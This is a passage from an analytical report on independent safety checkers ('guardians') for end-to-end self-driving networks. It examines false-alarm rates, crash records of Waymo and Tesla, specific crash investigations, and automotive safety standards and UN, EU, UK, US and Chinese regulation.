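The last row assumes the monitor's danger scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for safe moments and one for dangerous ones. The result at 5% implies the curves are about two standard deviations apart. If only one safe moment in 72 million is to exceed the threshold, the threshold must be 5.6 standard deviations above the average safe score, and only about one dangerous moment in 5,000 would exceed it. Catching 99.9% of dangerous moments at that threshold would require the curves to be nearly nine standard deviations apart.

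This calculation is too harsh in some ways. If a false alarm lasts two seconds, its 40 positive checks cause only one brake, and the permitted rate rises to about one in 1.8 million checks. Ordinary driving also has fewer near-collisions than these test scenes, so false alarms should be rarer. And the monitor doesn't have to flag every moment before a crash. At the 5% setting, it gave at least one alarm in 98 of 99 junction drives that ended in a crash, but at the 1% setting this fell to 64.

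Engineers could require three alarms in a row before the car brakes, but whatever causes one false alarm often causes the next. If false alarms in successive checks were independent, a rate of 0.24% per check would be low enough, since 0.0024³ is about one in 72 million. At the 1% setting on the motorway, the published percentages imply that the monitor raised an alarm in 30 of the 50 drives without a crash. Requiring three in a row reduced this only to 19, whereas almost none would have remained if the false alarms were independent. It also reduced the number of crash drives with an alarm from 21 of 25 to 16.

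Even one needless hard brake in 1,000 hours may be too many. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis driving ten hours a day would make ten such stops a day, each risking a rear-end crash. The rate of these crashes alone would stay below one per 10 million hours only if fewer than one in 10,000 needless brakes caused a crash.

False alarms do less harm when the guardian's first response is mild. Bansal and colleagues' guardian releases the accelerator for an obstacle in the next lane, and the rule-based guardian that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested first stops the car from accelerating, then brakes. A guardian that acts early and gently can use a lower alarm threshold, but the car then loses time more often.

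### Where guardians work badly

A guardian can't protect the car from an object it doesn't detect. The proof behind Bansal and colleagues' guardian covers only obstacles above a minimum height, so a low object on the road may fall outside the guarantee until the car is close. *Certified Control* gives the example of a parking barrier, whose thin arm can fall between two rows of lidar beams. The same guardian can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, so it would stop for both.

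Braking can also be the wrong response. In one of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' examples, the network steered into the oncoming lane and no permitted command remained, so the guardian stopped the car. The benchmark records this as a timeout rather than a collision. On a real road, a car that stopped there while passing the lorry could be hit head-on. It would need a safe path back into its own lane, which is why PGF includes a second driving system. *AutoAgent0* (2026) instead adds a recovery planner, which creates and revises paths when the guardian rejects all the network's proposals. Either method works only if a safe path still exists and the car has time to find it.

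Rules that drivers sometimes have to break are harder still. A guardian that always stops for red lights will block the car when a police officer waves it through. To allow an exception, the guardian must recognise the officer and interpret the gesture, which makes it more complex. Waymo uses a vision-language model to help its driver interpret such signals, but says these models are too slow for real-time control.

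In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A vehicle can make either error without being on course to hit anything, so a guardian that checked only for collisions could have allowed both.

A certificate would help less with an officer directing traffic than with an obstacle. Lidar points can show that a lane is clear, but not that the officer has authority. If the guardian relied on the driving network to identify the officer, one false detection could send the car through a red light.

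## Crash records and incidents on public roads

Waymo's robotaxis drive with a guardian and nobody at the wheel, while Tesla's end-to-end network mostly drives cars in which a person has to correct its mistakes. Both companies publish crash rates far below the American average. Waymo's advantage holds up against most objections, but Tesla's shrinks a great deal when measured against a fairer baseline. Neither company's crash rate shows how much a guardian contributes. Individual crashes are more useful for judging this, because investigators have often worked out what the car detected and when.

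### Waymo's record without a driver

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) published an analysis of more than 220 million driverless miles, up to the end of March. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's September update covers 271 million miles, up to the end of June, and puts the reduction at 95%. The published percentages and differences imply these counts:

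| Crashes in 271 million miles | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Because there were only three serious crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The count of serious crashes may also rise, because Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious and marks a crash as "unknown" until it has the report.

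Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. To estimate the human crash rate, it uses police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the counties where its cars drive, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor baseline for either city.

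Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault. It raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. It does not adjust the human rates for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, which probably makes its own cars look slightly worse than they should in those two comparisons. Waymo has published its method in peer-reviewed journals and offers the data for download, so outsiders can check the calculations.

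Waymo's lower rate of injury claims seems to have little to do with its cars being new, even though many of the human drivers were in old cars without automatic braking. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. There is no similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

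In Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*, David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative argues that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human-driven one. His point is fair for minor crashes, because human drivers never report many of them. For injuries, the gap between robotaxi and human rates is probably too large for mismatched data to explain.

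The result applies only to places like those where Waymo drives. The cars keep to city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and none of the five areas in the analysis gets much snow. The data on human drivers can't be adjusted for time of day. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to give a separate result for deaths.

Waymo's entire driverless history of 271 million miles amounts to about 11 million hours at an average of 25 mph. That is about a third of the 30 million failure-free hours that Mobileye's target would require, and it includes many versions of the software. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than the average human driver, but that is a much easier standard to meet than Mobileye's target.

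Crash figures by type also help in judging the risks a guardian adds, since needless braking can cause rear-end crashes. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former safety adviser to NHTSA, put the rear-end collision rate of self-driving cars at roughly twice that of human drivers. Waymo has now had 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle hit another from behind, compared with an expected 169 for human drivers. This 48% reduction is its smallest for any type of injury crash, far below the 96% reduction at junctions, so needless braking may still cause some of these crashes, but it hasn't made them more common than they are among human drivers.

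### Tesla's record with a driver

In February 2026, Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in the United States and Canada (Drive Tesla Canada, *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*). That is one major collision every 5.3 million miles. Tesla executives said in 2025 that FSD was ten times safer than human drivers, and the company later changed this to seven times. By November 2026 it claimed nine times fewer major collisions, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an article from a newsletter critical of Tesla.

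A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2026), found that mismatched crash definitions had inflated Tesla's original claim of a tenfold advantage over human drivers. For its own cars, Tesla counted crashes in which airbags deployed. For human drivers, it used federal data on crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, used airbag crashes for both, the advantage fell to about threefold.

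Tesla defends the tow-away data as the closest federal match for its major collisions. It also gives separate crash rates for human drivers on highways and on other roads. The federal data have no such breakdown, so Tesla splits the national rate in the proportions it sees among its own manually driven cars.

Even the threefold figure is too favourable. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle is 12.8 years old and less likely to have features such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on at the time or had switched off within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from FSD in a dangerous situation and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla doesn't count it as an FSD crash. A severe crash can also destroy the equipment that would have reported it, according to a letter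 to NHTSA from two senators (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

### Recalculating Tesla's advantage

Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas avoids the mismatch in definitions and much of the difference in vehicle age. Tesla considers this the most direct comparison. The figures are in Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard the company prepared to support its application for approval in Europe. They cover North America from January to October 2025, and the FSD figures include only cars with Tesla's newer computer.

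FSD had 61% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. But 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles, and highways have fewer crashes per mile. To correct for this, the table applies the manual collision rate on each type of road to the miles FSD drove there.

| Road | FSD miles | Expected collisions at the manual rate | FSD collisions |
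|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 million | 257 | 142 |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 201 million | 92 | 29 |
| Urban collector (busier local roads) | 423 million | 321 | 162 |
| Local access | 82 million | 82 | 49 |
| Total | 1,912 million | 752 | 382 |

On the same mix of roads, Teslas using FSD had 49% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas. It is therefore fairer to call FSD about twice as safe as manual driving in a Tesla than seven or nine times as safe as a human driver.

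The comparison may still be too generous to FSD. Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't adjust for weather, traffic, time of day or how complicated the situation was, and drivers may switch FSD off when conditions look difficult. The manual group also includes older Teslas. If the dashboard uses the five-second rule, some of the crashes it counts as manual followed an FSD error. About 350 such crashes, less than 3% of the 12,668 in the manual group, would erase FSD's advantage. Nobody outside Tesla can check how many there were.

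The reduction also comes from the network and driver together. Tesla itself argues in *Article 39* that FSD's safety is "not contingent on flawless performance" and depends partly on a driver who can take over. This is a good reason to let people use FSD under supervision, but it's also a reason not to treat the figures as evidence for driving without anyone at the wheel. FSD also has some automatic check, because Tesla's emergency braking can activate while FSD is driving.

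Tesla's European tests add little evidence of safety. Its engineers drove 793,000 miles there without a collision that Tesla attributed to FSD. At North American rates for the same types of road, manually driven Teslas would average only about 0.3 major collisions over that distance, so human drivers would probably have had none.

### Federal crash reports

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or self-driving systems. Tesla reported a record 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further deaths in the federal records. These counts include Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system.

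Between January and September 2026, Tesla reported 950 driver-assistance crashes in which airbags deployed. Motorhead calculates that such crashes rose by 160% on highways and 186% on other roads compared with the same months of 2025. These increases don't establish that FSD became more dangerous, because people may have driven further with it, and NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage. The reports also don't establish that the software was at fault. In their letter, the senators describe Tesla as the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crashes, which makes it hard for anyone else to judge what role the software played.

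### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026. On 22 July, it claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the end of September, the driverless fleet had covered nearly 2 million miles and had 24 reported crashes, according to Motorhead. Another 19 crashes had happened with a safety monitor on board.

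The driverless cars seem to be crashing less often per mile, although Motorhead argues that robotaxi crashes are rising faster than mileage. The driverless cars had nine crashes by the end of July, or about one every 42,000 miles if Tesla's July figure covers the same miles. They then had 15 in the next 1.6 million miles, or about one every 110,000 miles.

Many of the crashes were minor, and some were other people's fault. From mid-June to mid-July, both reported incidents involved human drivers hitting a stopped or parked Tesla (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*). The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, had eight crashes in its first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four of these happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 km/h (Webtekno,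 *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*). The two that caused injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver.

Critics have also used poor baselines. In February, Fortune (2026) counted 14 robotaxi crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. It compared this with one crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. By that comparison, the robotaxis were about eight times worse.

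The human figure seems to count crashes rather than the vehicles in them. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. An American vehicle is in a police-reported crash about once every 304,000 miles. The police also never hear about roughly 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. Adjusting for both gives a human figure of about one crash every 138,000 miles, so the robotaxis crashed about 2.4 times as often as human drivers, not eight times. Part of the remaining gap may come from contacts so slight that a human driver would not count them as crashes.

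Total crash counts show little difference between Tesla and Waymo. Tesla's driverless cars have crashed once every 83,000 miles, although with so few crashes the true figure could be from about 56,000 to 130,000. Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, have together filed more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021. Even if all of them were Waymo's, it would have filed about one for every 100,000 driverless miles.

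The injury figures are better for Tesla than its critics suggest. Motorhead mentions one injury crash among the 24. Over the same two million miles, human drivers would have had about six, at the rate Waymo uses for them in Austin, and Waymo's own cars would have had one at their Austin rate. That is enough driving to suggest that the robotaxis injure people less often than human drivers do, but far too little to rank them against Waymo. The comparison is also rough, because Tesla drives in other Texas cities too and may choose easier streets.

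Remote operators also sometimes drive Tesla's robotaxis, which would make any comparison of the networks harder. A remote operator was driving in five crashes, and in at least four of them the car had first stopped or been unable to continue by itself. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes one that Tesla formally classified as a remote-operator collision. None of the reports from Waymo or Zoox describes a remote operator driving at the time of a crash. Waymo's remote staff respond to requests from the car but do not drive it.

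### Driver interventions since 2024

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's figure of about 300 miles between critical interventions came from volunteers who recorded their drives with version 12.3.6 of FSD in spring 2024. The figure was rough because the volunteers decided which drives to submit and which interventions were critical. It is now mainly of historical interest because, according to Electrek, Tesla has moved on to versions 14 and 15.

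No equally well-defined figure is public for the current software. Tesla reports that drivers switched FSD off less often in 2025 than in 2024. Screens in a Tesla office in Utah show the distance between interventions, but a former employee told Reuters that this distance went "up and down like the stock market" with no consistent improvement. Both accounts could be true if drivers have become more comfortable with the system and releases still vary.

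The old figure still shows how much a supervising driver can contribute. In the second quarter of 2024, FSD cars with the newer computer had one major collision every 3.5 million miles. At one critical intervention every 300 miles, drivers would have stepped in about 12,000 times for each major collision. Most of those interventions probably didn't prevent a major collision, but if one in 100 did, drivers prevented more than 99% of the major collisions the cars would have had without them.

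### Why the records can't isolate the guardian

If Tesla's driverless cars injured people twice as often as Waymo's over 100 million miles, the difference might come from Waymo's guardian, but it might also come from lidar and radar, detailed maps, more cautious driving, better remote support or easier streets. The two companies differ in all of these, so more mileage would not show how much each one contributed.

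Waymo could provide better evidence by publishing how often its validation layer blocks a path, and simulations of what would have happened if the car had followed the blocked path. It could also simulate the same car with and without the layer. Either method would hold the sensors, maps and streets constant.

Wayve doesn't appear to have published a crash or intervention rate. Its evidence from public roads consists mainly of demonstrations in new cities, such as the press rides in Tokyo.

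Software changes also make every crash record hard to interpret. Between 2024 and 2025, Tesla's rate of major collisions with FSD rose by 17% on highways and fell by 40% to 43% on each other type of road. Only the fall on urban collector roads was statistically significant. An average over both years would not describe either year's software well.

Waymo combines all its driverless miles because each version of its system drives too little to produce many serious crashes, which also makes it hard to judge any single version. This is becoming easier now that the company drives more than 4 million miles a week. About 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash would be enough to show that a new version causes fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and driving that far would take less than a month. Thirty million hours without a failure would still take well over three years.

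### Crashes that a separate check would probably have prevented

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is the clearest case. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when an Uber test car hit her at 39 mph. The car had a modular system with cameras, radar and lidar, and the US National Transportation Safety Board could trace its errors step by step.

The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. It then classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash but then held off braking for a second, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms.

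Either of two guardians could have saved the pedestrian killed by Uber's test car. The safety driver was looking at her phone, and Uber's system disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking switched on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three, so a fairly simple separate system probably would have prevented the crash. Uber's modular design helped investigators explain the crash but did not prevent it.

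In March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, drove into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to IEEE Spectrum, the software estimated where the back of the bus would be from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and rejected lidar data that had located it correctly. Cruise then recalled the software in 300 cars. The crash is a strong argument for a guardian with its own access to the sensors. A guardian that checked the path against the raw lidar points would very likely have stopped the car, while one that relied on the main system's list of objects would have made the same mistake.

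Waymo had a similar failure in Phoenix in May 2024, when a driverless car pulling over in an alley hit a wooden utility pole at about 8 mph. The software had detected the pole but given it a low "damage score", an estimate of the harm from hitting it. Waymo recalled all 672 cars to correct the scoring and the maps. A guardian that stopped for any solid object would have prevented this crash, but it would also have stopped for a harmless twig. Waymo's safety reports had already described a separate back-up system for avoiding collisions, so the car probably had some kind of guardian that didn't stop it.

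### Crashes that a guardian could miss or make worse

In June 2022, a Cruise car was turning left across traffic in San Francisco when it braked hard and stopped in the middle of the junction. An oncoming Toyota Prius hit it, injuring people in both cars. According to IEEE Spectrum, Cruise's software had predicted that the Prius would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The Cruise car's original path was workable, and completing the turn would have been safer.

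A guardian that can only brake would not have prevented this crash, and one that made the same prediction could have caused it by itself. Mobileye's scheme could in principle have prevented it if the guardian had identified stopping as the dangerous option and the fallback had completed the turn. But both would have had to predict the Prius's movement correctly, which requires a second system that can drive well rather than a simple check.

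Tesla's crashes in poor visibility are relevant to whether a guardian needs different sensors from the driving system. In May 2026, NHTSA was investigating at least nine incidents in which FSD failed in conditions such as fog or sun glare, according to Carrier Management. One of them killed a pedestrian in Arizona in November 2023, before Tesla released its end-to-end network. That death is therefore not evidence against the current design, but the cars still depend on cameras.

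In each of these cases, the driver was the guardian and failed to prevent the crash, perhaps because the same glare or fog made it hard to see. A second network using the same cameras would probably have failed too. Radar can detect a car or a person through fog and isn't affected by the sun, so a guardian with radar would have had a better chance, provided it didn't filter out stationary objects as background.

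Two driverless Waymo cars hit the same pickup within minutes of each other in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes, and Waymo's software mispredicted how the pickup would move. The tow truck kept going after the first collision, and the software in the second car made the same error. Waymo recalled the software in 444 cars.

A guardian could have caught this error by checking the distance to the pickup's actual position, regardless of the direction it seemed to face. If the guardian had used the main system's prediction, or a separate network trained on the same data, it might well have accepted both paths. The second crash also shows why a rare error can matter more in a fleet than in a single human driver, since every car with the same software will make it.

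### Broken traffic rules

NHTSA is also investigating dozens of cases in which Teslas using FSD went through red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. The supervising drivers were again the only independent guardians, and they didn't stop the cars in time. A separate check with a map of the lanes could fairly easily reject a turn into the wrong lane. Red lights are harder because the guardian has to find the right light and read its colour, and if it used the same cameras as FSD, it could misread the light in the same way.

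Waymo has had comparable failures with a guardian on board. In December 2025, it recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that FSD had trouble with school buses too. The November 2026 recall, over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, was for similar errors.

A guardian could reject a path past a stopped school bus before any child stepped out only if it recognised the bus, detected its flashing lights and applied the local law.

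## What standards and regulators require

None of the main safety standards for self-driving cars requires a separate guardian, and neither does the regulation on automated driving that a UN forum adopted in June 2026. They require the maker to show, by argument and evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The maker of a pure end-to-end network can try to do that, but the oldest of these standards has much less demanding requirements for the network if an independent system checks it.

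### Splitting a safety requirement in two

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for functional safety, which means protection against hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. Engineers list the hazards, such as the car steering into oncoming traffic, and rate each one for severity (S0 to S3), exposure to situations where it could do harm (E0 to E4), and controllability (C0 to C3, with C3 the hardest to control). Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Hazards that rate below A need only ordinary quality management (QM).

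Controllability depends on whether anyone is supervising. Under the standard's guidance, a hazard is rated C1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 otherwise. When severity and exposure are both at their highest, these ratings correspond to levels B, C and D respectively. Removing the driver can therefore raise the requirement from B to D even if the network stays the same.

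An ASIL describes how carefully engineers must work. At level D, the standard also sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware fault per 100 million hours, but it sets no target failure rate for software.

Engineers can lower the level that each part must meet by giving the same safety requirement to two independent parts. The standard permits these splits:

| Level of the requirement | Levels of the two parts |
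|---|---|
| D | D and QM, C and A, or B and B |
| C | C and QM, or B and A |
| B | B and QM, or A and A |
| A | A and QM |

The doer/checker architecture uses the first split. The guardian meets level D, and the company can develop and retrain the driving network under ordinary quality management.

Without a guardian, the network alone must meet level D. The standard doesn't forbid this, but its methods rely on engineers specifying what each piece of software should do and then checking the code against that specification. Engineers could run every line of code that executes a network, and confirm that its arithmetic is correct, without learning whether the network stops for a lorry.

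The guardian's maker has a similar problem if the guardian uses a neural network to detect objects, because that network has to meet level D. A split into two parts, each at level B, is less demanding, but level B is still much stricter than ordinary quality management.

Any split also requires the two parts to be independent. Engineers have to look for causes that could make both parts fail, such as a shared power supply, and if they find one that they can't remove or control, each part must meet the original level. They do this by analysis and don't have to count shared failures, so an assessor could accept a split without knowing whether the two parts share 1% of their failures or 0.07%, the most that Mobileye's target of one failure in 10 million hours allows.

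The analysis also covers only malfunctions. A network and a guardian with separate computers and cameras could pass it, yet both could miss an oncoming car in low sun without either malfunctioning.

### Hazards when nothing has broken

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because a system isn't good enough for the situation, even though every part works as designed. The standard calls a situation that exposes such a weakness a "triggering condition" (Burton and McDermid, *Closing the gaps*, 2023). Engineers search for triggering conditions and then improve the system or restrict where it may drive. They must also argue that the conditions they haven't found are rare enough.

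A pure network can follow this process as well as any other design. If low sun is the trigger, the company can add training data, add a radar or keep the car off the road at those hours. The undiscovered conditions, which are rare corner cases, are much harder to deal with. Burton and McDermid say the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for them.

Burton, then at Fraunhofer IKS, and McDermid, of the University of York, think that systems must also cope with conditions that nobody foresaw. One design they discuss has a managing system that monitors the main one and changes its behaviour when the risk gets too high. This is close to a guardian, and they say its main difficulty is recognising dangers that the main system has missed. They leave end-to-end learning out of their proposals because it raises "a raft of open issues", so their framework does not show whether a pure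 network can be certified.

Two newer documents deal more directly with AI and automated driving. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) summarises both. Under ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), developers should identify hazards specific to AI, define the boundaries of each AI component, check the quality and coverage of the training data, and monitor the AI in use. A pure network has only two obvious boundaries, its sensor inputs and the path it outputs. A guardian could do the monitoring, but so could a system that only records unusual behaviour.

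ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, extends the earlier standards to cars in which the driver is no longer the fallback. It treats an AI algorithm as a software component that needs its own safety documents and validation. It also requires the company to monitor its cars after release, investigate incidents and assess the effect of each change. For a retrained network, this assessment includes looking for new failures in situations the old version handled.

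UL 4600, an American standard whose drafting Koopman led, is a guide to judging safety cases. It lists hazards and questions that a safety case must address, but sets no pass mark and doesn't prescribe a design. Koopman and Widen (2024) stress in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 leave the choice of technology open. Makers must still analyse hazards and account for common-cause failures. If an end-to-end network drives without a separate guardian, a single wrong output can cause a crash, so the maker has to explain in the safety case why that is acceptable.

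These standards are mostly voluntary. Koopman and Widen knew of no country that required ISO 26262 for conventional cars, although Germany seemed to encourage it strongly for fully automated ones.

### The UN regulation

The UN's rules come in two versions because countries approve cars in different ways. One is a global technical regulation for a group of countries that includes the United States and China. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it. The other version, Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals, including EU members, the United Kingdom and Japan.

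Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it takes effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

The UN's draft global regulation requires a self-driving system to be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Mobileye set out two similar requirements in 2024. The UN's human standard is stricter than matching the average crash record, which includes drunk and distracted drivers.

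UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists requirements for makers, including an audited safety management system, results from simulation, track and road tests, a recorder in each vehicle, and continuous monitoring after release. The law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft rules as centred on the safety case, with no numerical performance limits and no required technology. One of the draft's general requirements is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS stands for automated driving system.

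Nobody can test such a general requirement directly. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how manufacturers handle this under an older UN regulation on automated lane keeping. For a specific requirement, such as a minimum following distance, they can submit a table of test results. For a general one, they show how the car responds in relevant scenarios and argue that this is good enough. Both kinds of requirement concern the car's behavior, so a pure network can meet them in principle.

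The part of the UN rules closest to a guardian requirement concerns failures. A June 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require makers to describe how the system responds to a failure, including by fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems or switching functions off. It does not specify which of these measures a car must have. Tesla could describe its two chips, for example, even though both run the same networks. A fallback also helps only if something detects the failure, and a network that classifies a lorry as open road with high confidence may give no sign of an error.

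Makers also have some say in what counts as competent and careful. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), that would have each maker explain how it applies the concept. One maker might compare its car with a mathematical model of an alert driver and another might list the behaviour expected of a good driver, so the same network could pass one test and fail the other.

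### National rules

The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since August 2022. Burton and McDermid describe them as a fixed set of scenarios and tests, plus a review of the maker's safety concept, a credibility check on its simulation, and reporting after release. They also link the rules to a target of one hazardous event in 10 million hours. Mobileye's target uses the same number for critical interventions, which may not be equivalent to hazardous events. Demonstrating that rate would take 30 million failure-free hours, far more than any approval test, so the authority has to rely on the maker's argument before release and on fleet data afterwards.

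In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the standard of a careful and competent human driver. British safety law more generally expects companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Koopman and Widen contrast this with the American and European criterion, the absence of unreasonable risk.

The British principle could require a guardian even though no rule mentions one. If a guardian with radar would prevent many crashes at modest cost, a company would have to explain why it hadn't fitted one, even if its cars were already safer than human drivers. It is still unclear whether assessors will apply the principle this way to self-driving cars.

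The United States has no federal safety standard for self-driving systems. Makers certify their own cars against the existing standards, some of which have test procedures that assume a driver's seat and a steering wheel. A car without a steering wheel could therefore fail to comply, but none of the standards requires a guardian. States can add their own conditions, and in 2023 California withdrew Cruise's permission to run driverless cars.

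Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the UN text into its own rules. In February 2026, a member of Congress introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over self-driving cars. In July, NHTSA asked for comments on planned non-binding guidance that may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and validation, and the comment period runs until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

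China is writing the most detailed rules. Its mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems will build on the UN text and add more specific technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the draft was finished by June and was awaiting approval. The draft includes standardised test scenarios, which make cars easier to compare. But a company can train its network on scenarios it knows in advance, so passing them is weaker evidence of how the car will handle other situations.

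Current rules in the United States therefore do not prohibit driverless cars without a guardian, and it is doubtful that rules elsewhere do. Tesla's driverless robotaxis already carry passengers in Texas, and no federal authority had to approve their network first.

### What the Dutch authority approved

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's supervised end-to-end driving system in April 2026, making the Netherlands the first European country to approve it, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must stay attentive and remain fully responsible.

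Tesla's application relied on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which covers technology that doesn't fit the existing rules. The maker has to show that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. A national authority can then approve it for its territory, and other countries may accept that approval while the EU decides.

Tesla gave RDW and Swedish regulators crash statistics that it had published itself. Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers about the figures, and ten were critical (Gore-Langton, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026). The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to reopen the approval. RDW denied that Tesla had misled it and said it had tested the cars itself (Nieuws.nl, *RDW*, 2026).

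RDW's own tests are better evidence than Tesla's crash comparison, but outsiders need the details to judge how much the tests prove. Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go Public* (2026) suggests that Tesla would rather keep its data secret. Schröder's *Tesla FSD in Europa* (2026) reports that internal emails show Tesla put pressure on RDW during the review.

In November RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a cut from 50% to 10% in how far the system can exceed the speed limit (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Where the limit is 100 km/h, this reduces the top speed from 150 to 110 km/h and the braking distance by almost half. An authority can set and test a limit like this without knowing how the network plans its path.

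By 1 December, RDW had recorded no incidents with the system that required the authority to intervene, according to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026). This is reassuring, but it covers less than eight months, and a serious incident may not lead an authority to act. EU member states may vote on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's briefing *Q&A* (2026).

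Even an EU-wide approval would cover the network only while an attentive driver supervises it, so it would not settle whether a pure network can drive without a guardian.

### Wayve's safety case

A company that wants approval for a driverless network needs a much stronger argument than Tesla needed in the Netherlands. The most detailed public example for an end-to-end system is a case study by Chen and colleagues, which applies the Assurance 2.0 method to AV2.0, Wayve's driving system. One co-author works at Wayve and the others at the University of Warwick.

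In Assurance 2.0, engineers break a broad claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each. They must also list reasons to doubt each claim, called "defeaters", and either answer them or accept them as remaining risks. Suppose the claim is that the network stops for pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans, and the evidence is 3,000 simulated encounters without a collision. One defeater would be that the simulator was trained on the same recordings as the network and may leave out the kinds of pedestrian missing from those recordings.

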